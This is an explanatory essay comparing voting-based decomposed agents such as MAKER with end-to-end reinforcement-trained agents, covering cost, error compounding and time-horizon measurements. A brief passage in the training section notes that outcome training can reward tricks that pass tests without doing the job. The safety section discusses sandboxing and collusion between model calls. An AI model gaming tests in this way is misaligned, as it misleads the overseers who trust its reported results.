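# Cost, latency and competitiveness of massively decomposed AI agents against end-to-end trained agents

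## Two ways to build an agent for long tasks

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running code, opening files, searching the web or sending messages. Engineers call the code, prompts and tools around the model its harness. They can organize a job that takes thousands of actions in two opposite ways. An end-to-end trained agent is one model that plans and acts in a single long loop. Its developer has trained it on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards runs that end well. A massively decomposed agent splits the job into very many tiny steps, gives each step to a separate model call (a microagent) and checks each answer, usually by asking several times and choosing an answer by vote.

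Researchers disagree about which design will handle most long tasks. Some expect that dividing a task into small steps and voting on each one will be more reliable. Others expect a single trained agent to make the division and voting unnecessary. A third group thinks the model should decide when to divide a task.

Much of the interest in the question comes from safety. Advocates of decomposition claim that narrow parts are safer. A call that receives one small question and returns one small answer has little room to pursue a plan of its own, and a person or a program can check what went in and what came out. In a loop of several thousand actions, by contrast, the reason for any one action may lie hours back in the record. Harmless-looking pieces can still add up to a harmful whole, so somebody has to check the overall plan. Even if the claim holds, a safer design only helps if it is used,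 and that depends partly on the alignment tax, which is the extra money, waiting time or unfinished tasks that result from building a system in the safer way. A company might accept a 5% tax out of caution, but probably few would pay fifty times the price unless the law required it.

### One puzzle, done both ways

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two extremes on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

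At one extreme, a single model call receives the rules and the starting position and writes out the whole list of moves. A language model conditions each piece of text it produces on everything before it, so by move 900 it is working with 899 earlier moves, nearly all of them irrelevant. Meyerson and colleagues cite tests in which leading reasoning models of 2025 did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

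At the other extreme, a short program calls the model once per move. It puts the current position into a prompt, the model returns one move and the resulting position, and the program copies that position into the next prompt. No call receives the full history. Every intermediate size is also possible. If the task has s steps and each call handles m of them, m = s gives the single call and m = 1 gives full decomposition. The team solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake using m = 1 and a vote on every move.

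Hanoi is an easy case for decomposition, though, because the position of the disks captures everything relevant from earlier moves, so each call needs only a few lines of context. An end-to-end agent with a code tool would generate the million moves with a dozen lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues concede this, but reply that they wanted a test bed for how far step-by-step execution can scale, which is a reasonable but limited answer.

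Many long tasks are different. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives as its typical multi-hour task debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. On that description, a step in the fifth hour depends on the previous four, and a microagent would need either a record of those hours or a very good summary of them.

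### Designs between the extremes

In a fixed workflow, a programmer decides the steps in advance and ordinary code calls the model at each one. For example, the code might call the model to read the figures off an invoice, then to compare them with the order, and then to draft a reply. The Hanoi system is an extreme example of a fixed workflow.

In a system with a lead agent and subagents, the model divides the task. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works this way when it delegates. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as a separate instance of the model that starts with a fresh record, does its part and returns only the result. Three subagents can search three parts of a codebase at once, and the main session receives three summaries instead of dozens of files. A subagent handles a far larger piece of work than a microagent does. It may run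 a long loop of tool calls, and its result is usually not checked by voting.

Anthropic recommends delegation when a job requires exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts, and a single session when each step builds on everything the earlier steps produced. In Tower of Hanoi, each step also depends on the last, but the task is easy to split because each call needs so little information from the one before. Dependence between steps seems to matter less than how much information each step needs from earlier ones.

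### Tokens, context and caching

Models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Providers commonly charge for each token the model reads and more for each token it writes. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so in a single loop each new call has to include the whole record so far: instructions, files, earlier actions and their results. The context window is the most text that one call can take in. Anthropic notes that responses slow down and token costs rise as the window fills.

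Suppose a task takes 100 calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The first call reads 1,000 tokens, the last reads 100,000, and all 100 together read 5.05 million. One hundred microagents that each read 1,000 tokens would read 100,000 in total, about a fiftieth as much.

Prompt caching closes most of that gap. The provider stores its processing of the text in one call and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. In the example, 4.95 million of the loop's tokens are repeats. If a repeated token costs a tenth of the normal rate, the loop's reading costs as much as 595,000 fresh tokens. If the microagents vote, with six samples for every step, they read 600,000 tokens, which removes their saving. They also write every answer six times, and caching doesn't discount written tokens.

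### How errors compound

If each model call gets its step right with probability p, errors on different steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task beyond repair, then the chance of correctly finishing a task of s steps is p^s. A 1,000-step task succeeds about 37% of the time at p = 0.999, but only about four times in 100,000 at p = 0.99. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, a model could make no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps on average.

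This formula still applies when a task is cut into s separate calls, because each call can fail. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. Their case depends on raising p, partly through the shorter context and mostly through the vote on each step.

The assumption that nothing repairs an error is a strong one. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes by running tests or rereading its work. Its rate of lasting errors falls to one in 10,000 steps, and its chance of success over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Self-checking in a long loop and voting on every step both lower the rate of lasting errors, but they have different costs.

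The philosopher Toby Ord's 2025 essay *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* puts the idea in continuous form. It measures a task's length by the time a human would need for it, and assumes that the agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of that time. The probability of success on a task of length T is then 2^(−T/h), where the half-life h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is p^s in other units, so a per-step success rate of 0.999 corresponds to a half-life of 693 steps. Under this model, an agent reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% on tasks about one seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

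Real failures are less evenly spread across tasks than a constant risk would predict. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. Under a constant risk, an agent with the same half-success point would pass all six runs about 7% of the time on a 90-minute task and less than 1% of the time on a three-hour task. Success therefore depends a good deal on the particular task, and retrying will not help with the tasks that always fail. When independent attempts tend to make errors in the same place, those errors are correlated, and voting does not remove them.

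In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another departure from Ord's formula. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for the models. Under Ord's formula, a 30-minute task would carry fifteen times the risk of a two-minute one. The half-life is therefore a useful first approximation but a poor guide to any particular task.

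### Splitting, sampling and talking

The label "multi-agent" covers three largely unrelated techniques. Splitting assigns different parts of a task to different model calls. Sampling asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. Communication lets agents read and respond to one another's messages.

A system can use any of these without the rest. Self-consistency samples several answers to a whole question and takes the most common, without splitting the question. Meyerson and colleagues point out that coding systems often vote over complete programs in much the same way. Subagents in Claude Code split the work but report only to the main session. For jobs where agents must communicate with each other, Anthropic offers agent teams, which it describes as heavier and more expensive. The Hanoi system splits and samples, but deliberately keeps its voters from communicating,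 because a vote is no longer separate evidence once the voter has read another's answer.

So an experiment in which a group of chatting agents wastes its budget provides little evidence about voting on small steps. A gain from voting on whole answers is also not evidence for splitting the task.

### How long a task end-to-end agents can finish

The usual measure of an agent's ability to complete long tasks is the 50% time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time people took. The horizon is the human time at which a model's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than the human's.

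Newer models soon exceeded GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimates of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor ten weeks later. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

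These estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR later labeled everything above 16 hours unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that a plausible systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

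METR released its newest round of evaluations on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

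Newsroom America gives the trend as a doubling every four months. At that rate, 16 hours in March would have become about 70 by December, but extrapolations like this have drawn heavy criticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares one with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

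Some gap is expected. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that its human times are for someone new to the project, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is still surprisingly large, and a reason to be wary of reading "16 hours" as two days of an employee's job.

The time horizon also cannot settle how decomposed agents compare with end-to-end trained ones, because of what METR counts as a task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since they could be split among parallel workers. The Tower of Hanoi does not fit this rule neatly, because its moves must be made in order. A person moving one disk a second would need 291 hours to solve it with twenty disks, but the system that solved it hardly has a 291-hour horizon, because the work is the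 same one-second problem repeated.

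## The case for many small steps with voting

Meyerson and colleagues argue that an AI system can be made reliable by organizing its work differently, without a better model. The model in their Towers of Hanoi run made very roughly one error in every 1,000 moves. To have a 95% chance of completing a million moves unaided without a mistake, it would need an error rate about 20,000 times lower, or one in 20 million. They instead accept that the model makes errors and remove them one step at a time. In *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, the IT company whose AI lab led the work, Meyerson describes this as scaling reliability instead of model size.

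### Counting model calls

The argument about cost came earlier, when Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, proposed analyzing systems of agents the way computer scientists analyze a sorting program, by picking one basic operation, counting how often the system performs it, and asking how the count grows with the task. Their basic operation is a model producing one token, and they measure the compute it needs as the model's size multiplied by the amount of text it has to read. Dividing a task can lower both, because a narrow job needs less text and perhaps a smaller model.

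Meyerson and Qiu give the example of a codebase with many bugs. In the wasteful design, one agent finds a bug and a second rewrites the entire codebase to fix it, and both keep every earlier version in their context. In the focused design, each agent looks at a single function. They calculate that this reduces the second agent's work by a factor that grows with the number of bugs times the square of the number of functions. For 10 bugs in 100 functions of equal length, the factor is about 100,000.

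Much of this factor comes from a counting method that charges for the whole input again with every token the model writes, whereas providers bill the input once per call. Under provider billing, the wasteful agent would be charged for reading 5,500 functions' worth of text and writing 1,000, and the focused agent for reading 10 and writing 10. The focused agent still reads 550 times less and writes 100 times less, but few engineers would now choose the wasteful design. A single agent that edits only the faulty lines also avoids most of the waste.

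The focused design also depends on every function having a complete and correct description, so that an agent can judge it without seeing the rest. Meyerson and Qiu call this a strong and critical assumption. In another example, they assume an "oracle" divides the problem correctly at no cost.

The objection they take most seriously is that superintelligent AI will arrive before anyone needs this kind of analysis, and will then do its own optimizing. They replied in part that progress in language models seemed to be slowing, but the growth in time horizons since then has undercut that argument. Their other argument, which has held up better, is that even a superintelligence would not use its full power to add two single-digit numbers, so it would still have to decide which work to give to a smaller system.

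### How MAKER works

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, assigns one step to each call, votes on every step, and discards suspicious answers before they count as votes.

For Towers of Hanoi, each call receives the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a two-sentence strategy. Under this strategy, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

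The program requests each step several times and counts identical answers, meaning those that match in both the move and the resulting position. It stops as soon as one answer leads every other by k votes, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. With k = 3, the step is settled if the first three answers are identical. If they split two to one, the program needs at least two more. A fixed panel of nine voters, for example, would use nine calls on every step, while this rule uses extra calls only where the answers disagree.

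The third technique, red-flagging, discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format and samples a new one. For Hanoi, the format check requires each of the twenty disks to appear exactly once in the position, but it does not test whether the move is legal. Meyerson and colleagues first tried a program that repaired badly formatted answers, but dropped it because such answers often contained errors about the puzzle as well.

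### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting, since different wrong answers would split the votes against the right one.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Now swap every vote in it, right for wrong and wrong for right. The wrong answer wins this new sequence, and its probability is (1−p)^(w+k) × p^w. Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1−p))^k. The ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the odds that the vote as a whole comes out right. As a probability:

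chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, the odds that a single call is right are 99 to 1. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies those odds by 99, so a lead of two votes raises them to 9,801 to 1 and a lead of four to about 96 million to 1.

A task of s steps succeeds if every vote does, so its chance of success is the expression above raised to the power s. Setting this equal to a target t and solving for k gives the lead the system needs:

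k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1−p)/p), rounded up

The number of calls follows from how fast the lead grows. Each call raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1−p, an average gain of 2p−1. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p−1) calls. For the 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle and a 95% target, the results are:

| Per-step success rate (p) | Lead needed (k) | Calls per step | Calls for the whole task | Predicted chance of zero errors |
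|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.15 million | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.28 million | 98.9% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million | 97.6% |

The predicted chances exceed 95% because k has to be a whole number and is rounded up. The rounding makes a large difference at p = 0.999, where a lead of two would give only a 35% chance of finishing without an error.

Each extra vote in the required lead, k, multiplies the odds that a step is correct, so k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. At p = 0.99, a billion-step task needs a lead of six instead of the four needed for a million steps, so each step costs 50% more. Without voting, going from a million steps to a billion would require a model with an error rate a thousand times lower.

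The required lead and the number of calls per step rise sharply as p approaches one half. At p = 0.6, the puzzle needs a lead of 42 and about 210 calls per step. If p is below one half and the wrong calls agree, the wrong answer usually wins, and a larger k makes that more likely. The calculation also uses the same p for every step, so it leaves out correlated errors. A single step with p = 0.5 would halve the chance of finishing, whatever the value of k.

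### What the formula implies for larger pieces

Meyerson and colleagues also work out the cost when each call handles m steps instead of one. A call's answer is then right only if all m steps are, which happens with probability p^m. They assume the right answer competes for votes with one wrong answer, which contains a single mistake. Together these two answers make up a fraction p^(m−1) of all samples. The rest add cost without producing usable votes, so the cost grows exponentially with m. At p = 0.99, a usable vote takes 2.7 samples when each call handles 100 steps, and about 23,000 when it handles 1,000.

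Cognizant concludes from this calculation that splitting a task into single steps allows reliability to scale in a way that larger models alone cannot achieve. The calculation does not support a conclusion this broad, because it compares MAKER with a system that votes on long answers and counts two answers as agreeing only if they match at every step. An end-to-end trained agent does not vote this way, and correct answers need not match. For example, a set of tests would accept two correct programs that have almost no lines in common.

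The calculation also assumes that agents never correct their mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right but fixes nine in ten of its mistakes would finish a 1,000-step task correctly 37% of the time. With a reliable test of the finished result, it would need about three attempts on average, rather than the 23,000 it would need if it fixed none. How often real agents catch their own mistakes has to be measured. The exponential curve is a good reason not to vote on long transcripts, but we can infer little from it about agents that don't use voting.

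### The million-step run

Before running the full puzzle, the team estimated p for a range of models on randomly chosen moves. This is easy for Hanoi because a program can compute every correct move in advance. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and two smaller non-reasoning models, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano. The team also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-v3.1 down to Llama-3.2-3B.

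Error rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew, as the theory requires. Small non-reasoning models did about as well on single moves as more advanced reasoning models. Of the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task.

The table above shows that further gains in accuracy matter little once accuracy is high. A model with one error in 1,000 needs 3.0 calls per step, and a model with one in 100 needs 4.1. The first model makes a tenth of the errors but is worth only about a third more per call. Meyerson and colleagues point out that a more expensive reasoning model would cost more overall even if it never made a mistake, because of the price of a million calls. They estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars over the other proprietary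 models.

The open-weight gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost, but the team chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B, which matters over millions of calls. OpenAI's list price for gpt-4.1-mini was $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. If each call uses about 700 input tokens and 400 output tokens, 3.15 million calls would cost roughly $2,900.

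The team set k to 3 and discarded answers longer than 750 tokens. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only the first three votes. The number of undecided steps then fell by a steady proportion each round, so later rounds added almost nothing to the cost. A simpler rule, which accepts the first answer to receive three votes whatever its lead, would also have solved the puzzle.

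One step, move 10,241, took 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13, but many samples misread which end of a peg's list was the top and moved disk 13 onto a peg they thought had disk 14 on top. That peg actually had disk 2 on top, so the move was illegal, and a few lines of code could have rejected it. The right answer eventually pulled ahead, and its lead kept growing when the team drew more samples. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

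Red-flagging helped mainly with such steps. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones, but long answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate. The team also counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. There should have been one or two if errors were independent and equally likely on every step. There were far more with the repair program and a generous length limit, and stricter filtering removed some of them.

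A small pilot could easily miss a step like move 10,241. In preliminary tests, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging about typical moves, but one bad move is enough to ruin the run, and a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any particular move out of a million.

### The safety claims

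Meyerson and colleagues also claim safety benefits. They argue that a narrow call is easier to check and to sandbox, meaning to confine so that it cannot affect anything else, and that calls run separately have less opportunity to collude. Most of the work can go to small models, which they regard as less dangerous than powerful ones. They also suggest, as Meyerson and Qiu had, that small, narrowly focused models are less likely to become sentient and suffer.

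These arguments rest on the design, and the Hanoi run did not test them. A system that can only move disks cannot do harm, so the run is not evidence that one able to send email or change a database would be safe.

### Why not write a program?

An agent with a code tool does not need the million calls, because the two-sentence strategy in MAKER's prompt is already nearly a program. This was also true of 2025 models. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) recounts a 2025 report by Opus and Lawsen that models which failed to write out the moves of such puzzles could write a function that produced the complete solution.

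*A 3D Characterization Framework for Intelligent Sequential Decision Making* (2026) reports a related experiment on the Tower of Hanoi with two to seven disks. Language models wrote one function that generates the possible next positions and another that recognizes the goal. An ordinary search program can then use these functions to look for the solution. In the best case, each function took a single model call to write. Blind search would be slow for twenty disks, which have about 3.5 billion possible positions, but the strategy in MAKER's prompt makes search unnecessary.

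Meyerson and colleagues defend the puzzle as a test of execution (carrying out a plan) rather than insight (coming up with one). They supplied the plan and barred tools, which let them measure execution alone. This defense of the experiment is fair, and Cognizant likewise says that MAKER is about executing a known plan. But it does not justify Cognizant's other claim, that MAKER shows a "multi-agent advantage" by doing what no single agent can, since a single agent with a code tool can solve the puzzle in a few calls instead of three million.

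MAKER would be worth its cost on long tasks whose steps no program can do, such as deciding whether each of a million letters contains a complaint. Voting may well reduce a model's mistakes on such a task. But people would disagree about some of the letters, and nobody could compute the right answers in advance to measure p. In Hanoi the right answers can be computed, which makes it the best case for testing the method but also means that a program could do the task without MAKER.

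Supplying the plan also spares the agents the work of dividing the task. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with a version in which agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on them. It got every five-digit by five-digit multiplication right, and 95% of the six-digit ones. However, a calculator can solve these problems, and they are much shorter than the Hanoi run.

### Tests and extensions in 2026

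Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the million-step run. Cognizant's *Latest AI Research & Innovations* (2026), a round-up from May, lists new work by several of the same researchers on fine-tuning, web research and simulated societies of agents, but no successor to MAKER. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical theory based on the principle that splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors near zero, and presents MAKER as an example of that principle. It describes the match as only structural, because MAKER's repeated random sampling differs from the theory's fixed logical checks.

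Pushkin and Abbé ran the closest thing to an independent test. They gave models one step per call on two puzzles and compared the results with and without first-to-ahead-by-3 voting. On Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. Voting can correct errors at that rate, which is how they explain MAKER's success.

The second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, was harder. A row holds n red and n blue checkers with one empty cell between the colors, and the player must swap the two colors by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n+1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of its attempts at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. Yet the same method completed a million moves of another puzzle, and the prompt contained the full strategy both times.

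Most moves in Checkers Jumping had an error rate near zero, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. More votes do not help on those moves. GPT-5.2 with voting solved every attempt at n = 14, none at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16, so the length of the task was not the main problem. Different models failed on largely different moves, which suggests that mixing models might help, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

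The paper's remedy, LEAD, gives the model somewhat larger pieces when a step looks doubtful. The program first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the program picks the disputed move by a vote among these sequences. A mistake can then show up as a contradiction a few moves later, and the model may correct it. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of its attempts at n = 13, but it used about 7.0 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. Undoing some of the decomposition improved the results, which is evidence against the idea that the smallest possible step is always best.

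Pushkin and Abbé did not include red-flagging in their test, and they doubt that it would catch errors a model makes confidently. It might have done so in this puzzle, because the typical error on the hardest moves they examined was to drop or add one checker in a long row of identical ones, which makes the board the wrong length. MAKER's format check for Hanoi rejected any position with a missing or extra disk, and a similar check here would have discarded those boards before the vote. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against voting alone than against the full system. However, to write such a check, a programmer must know some property that every right answer has, and many kinds of work have no property as simple as the number of checkers.

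Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tested splitting on ledger reconciliation, a task closer to office work. A single agent becomes less accurate as its record grows, which they call the attention tax. A chain of agents loses information each time one agent summarizes its work for the next, which they call the handoff tax. They measured both on gpt-oss-20B and predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at about ten transactions. When they ran the comparison at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the chain beat the single agent each time, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction.

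This is good evidence that splitting can help on a task with more realistic dependencies between steps, but it comes from one task and one small model. A model trained on long tasks might lose less accuracy as its record grows, so the crossover might come later or not at all.

The same framework helps explain why Hanoi suits MAKER so well. Handoffs between steps lose almost no information. If one handoff in 10,000 on some other task left out a detail that mattered later, that would happen about a hundred times over a million steps. Voting could not repair these omissions, because every voter on the next step would receive the same incomplete input.

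## The case for one agent trained on whole tasks

A single agent that keeps its whole record in view has no handoffs where details can get lost. Supporters of this approach also argue more broadly that people are poor at deciding in advance how an AI system should do a task, and that a trained model eventually does better without the structure people build for it.

### The bitter lesson

The broader argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. His reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount of it, in which case building in human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve a system. This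 helps in the short term, but over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing becomes available, and general methods that can use it perform better.

Chess is the usual example. *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (Mollick, 2025) recounts how programmers spent decades writing rules about openings, king safety and control of the center. Deep Blue, the first computer to beat the best human player, used some of this knowledge but also searched 200 million positions a second. Google's AlphaZero later dropped the human knowledge and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

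Mollick, who studies AI and management, sees the same contrast between two agents of 2025. Manus runs on Anthropic's Claude with hundreds of lines of handwritten instructions, including detailed ones for the to-do list it always makes first. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent by scoring the finished work. Mollick asked both for a graph comparing the ratings of the best human and computer chess players over time. Both produced one, but ChatGPT agent found more credible sources. When he asked for a working Excel version, only ChatGPT agent's was free of errors.

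One request proves little, and Mollick says he does not know which agent is better. He argues that improving Manus takes more careful handwork, while improving ChatGPT agent takes more chips and more examples. MAKER, the voting system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, depends on handwork even more than Manus does. Its designers chose the size of each step, wrote the strategy into the prompt and specified what a well-formed answer looks like.

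### How training on outcomes works

To train a model on whole tasks, a developer needs a collection of tasks and a way to score the finished result, such as tests that a program has to pass. The model attempts each task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. The training software then adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

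In one common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how far an attempt's score is from the average for that task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25, so every choice in the two passing attempts gets an adjustment of +0.75, and every choice in the six failing ones gets −0.25. Nobody has to say which choices mattered. If a useless habit appears in all eight attempts, its adjustments cancel out, because 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. A habit that appears mostly in the passing attempts grows stronger.

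A model can learn to recover from errors through the same arithmetic. Suppose it breaks something partway through each of 100 attempts. In 20 of them it happens to rerun the tests, and 12 of those attempts pass. Of the other 80, four pass. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to rerun tests after a change, even though no one wrote a rule telling it to. It can learn to plan in the same way, if attempts that begin by reading the relevant files pass more often than those that begin by editing. A model that only imitates finished human work has less chance to learn either habit, because people usually remove their false starts before they publish.

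The method's problems grow with the length of the task. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A long task also takes more computing per attempt, and one score at the end has to cover thousands of choices. Training rewards whatever scores well, which may include tricks that satisfy the tests without doing the job. This is a serious drawback for safety. The designer of a fixed workflow knows which steps it will take, whereas Mollick could only describe ChatGPT agent's route to its graph as mysterious.

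### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

The formula for compounding errors, p^s, usually serves as an argument against long unaided runs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it into an argument for better models. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate:

steps = ln(success rate) / ln(p)

An agent with a per-step success rate of p = 0.99 can complete a 69-step task 50% of the time. At p = 0.999 the length rises to 693 steps, and at p = 0.9999 to 6,931. The improvement from 0.999 to 0.9999 is less than a tenth of a percentage point and would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

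This weakens the case for voting, but only gradually. To finish the million-move Hanoi run unaided, the model would have needed an error rate about 20,000 times lower, which is a little over 14 halvings. Under the formula, the error rate halves whenever the horizon doubles. This would take almost five years if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than eight with the seven-month doubling that Sinha and colleagues cite. The estimate is rough because it applies a trend from software tasks to a puzzle, but it suggests that ordinary progress will not soon replace voting on the few tasks that have a million steps and fail if any step is wrong.

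Sinha and colleagues then measured how well models carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the researchers could make it as long as they liked.

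They began by giving the models one word per turn and telling them to answer without reasoning first. The models came from two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, it would be getting at most about 95% of turns right, far below its accuracy on the first. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, although the small ones could already do a single step.

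### Models that read their own mistakes

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so a constant p did not describe these models. The researchers suspected that errors in a model's own record make new errors more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. To test this, they replaced the record with an artificial one with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100.

When the record was fully correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, and larger size did not prevent the decline. Sinha and colleagues think this happens because language models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, so they tend to continue a record full of errors with another error.

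By contrast, Qwen3 reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to think before each answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text toward getting the task right. They also suggest that the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning was no longer in the record and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

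The second explanation also favors decomposition. A microagent sees earlier mistakes only if they have changed the current state, so it cannot fall into this pattern. When Sinha and colleagues showed non-reasoning models only the most recent turns, accuracy improved, and it improved more as the window shrank. The problem can be removed by training a single agent or by giving microagents a short context, but a short context works only when the recent turns contain everything the next step needs, as they do in this task.

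Telling a model to check its work was less effective than training. When models were prompted to verify their earlier total before each turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner and then did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Voting also helped only slightly. The team had a Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters answer each turn many times without reasoning and took the majority answer, using as many tokens in total as the model would have used to reason once. This fell well short of reasoning. The result is evidence that a model should reason before it answers, but we can't infer much about MAKER from it. MAKER's voters each start from a fresh prompt and have room to write out their reasoning, while these voters shared one growing record and had to answer immediately.

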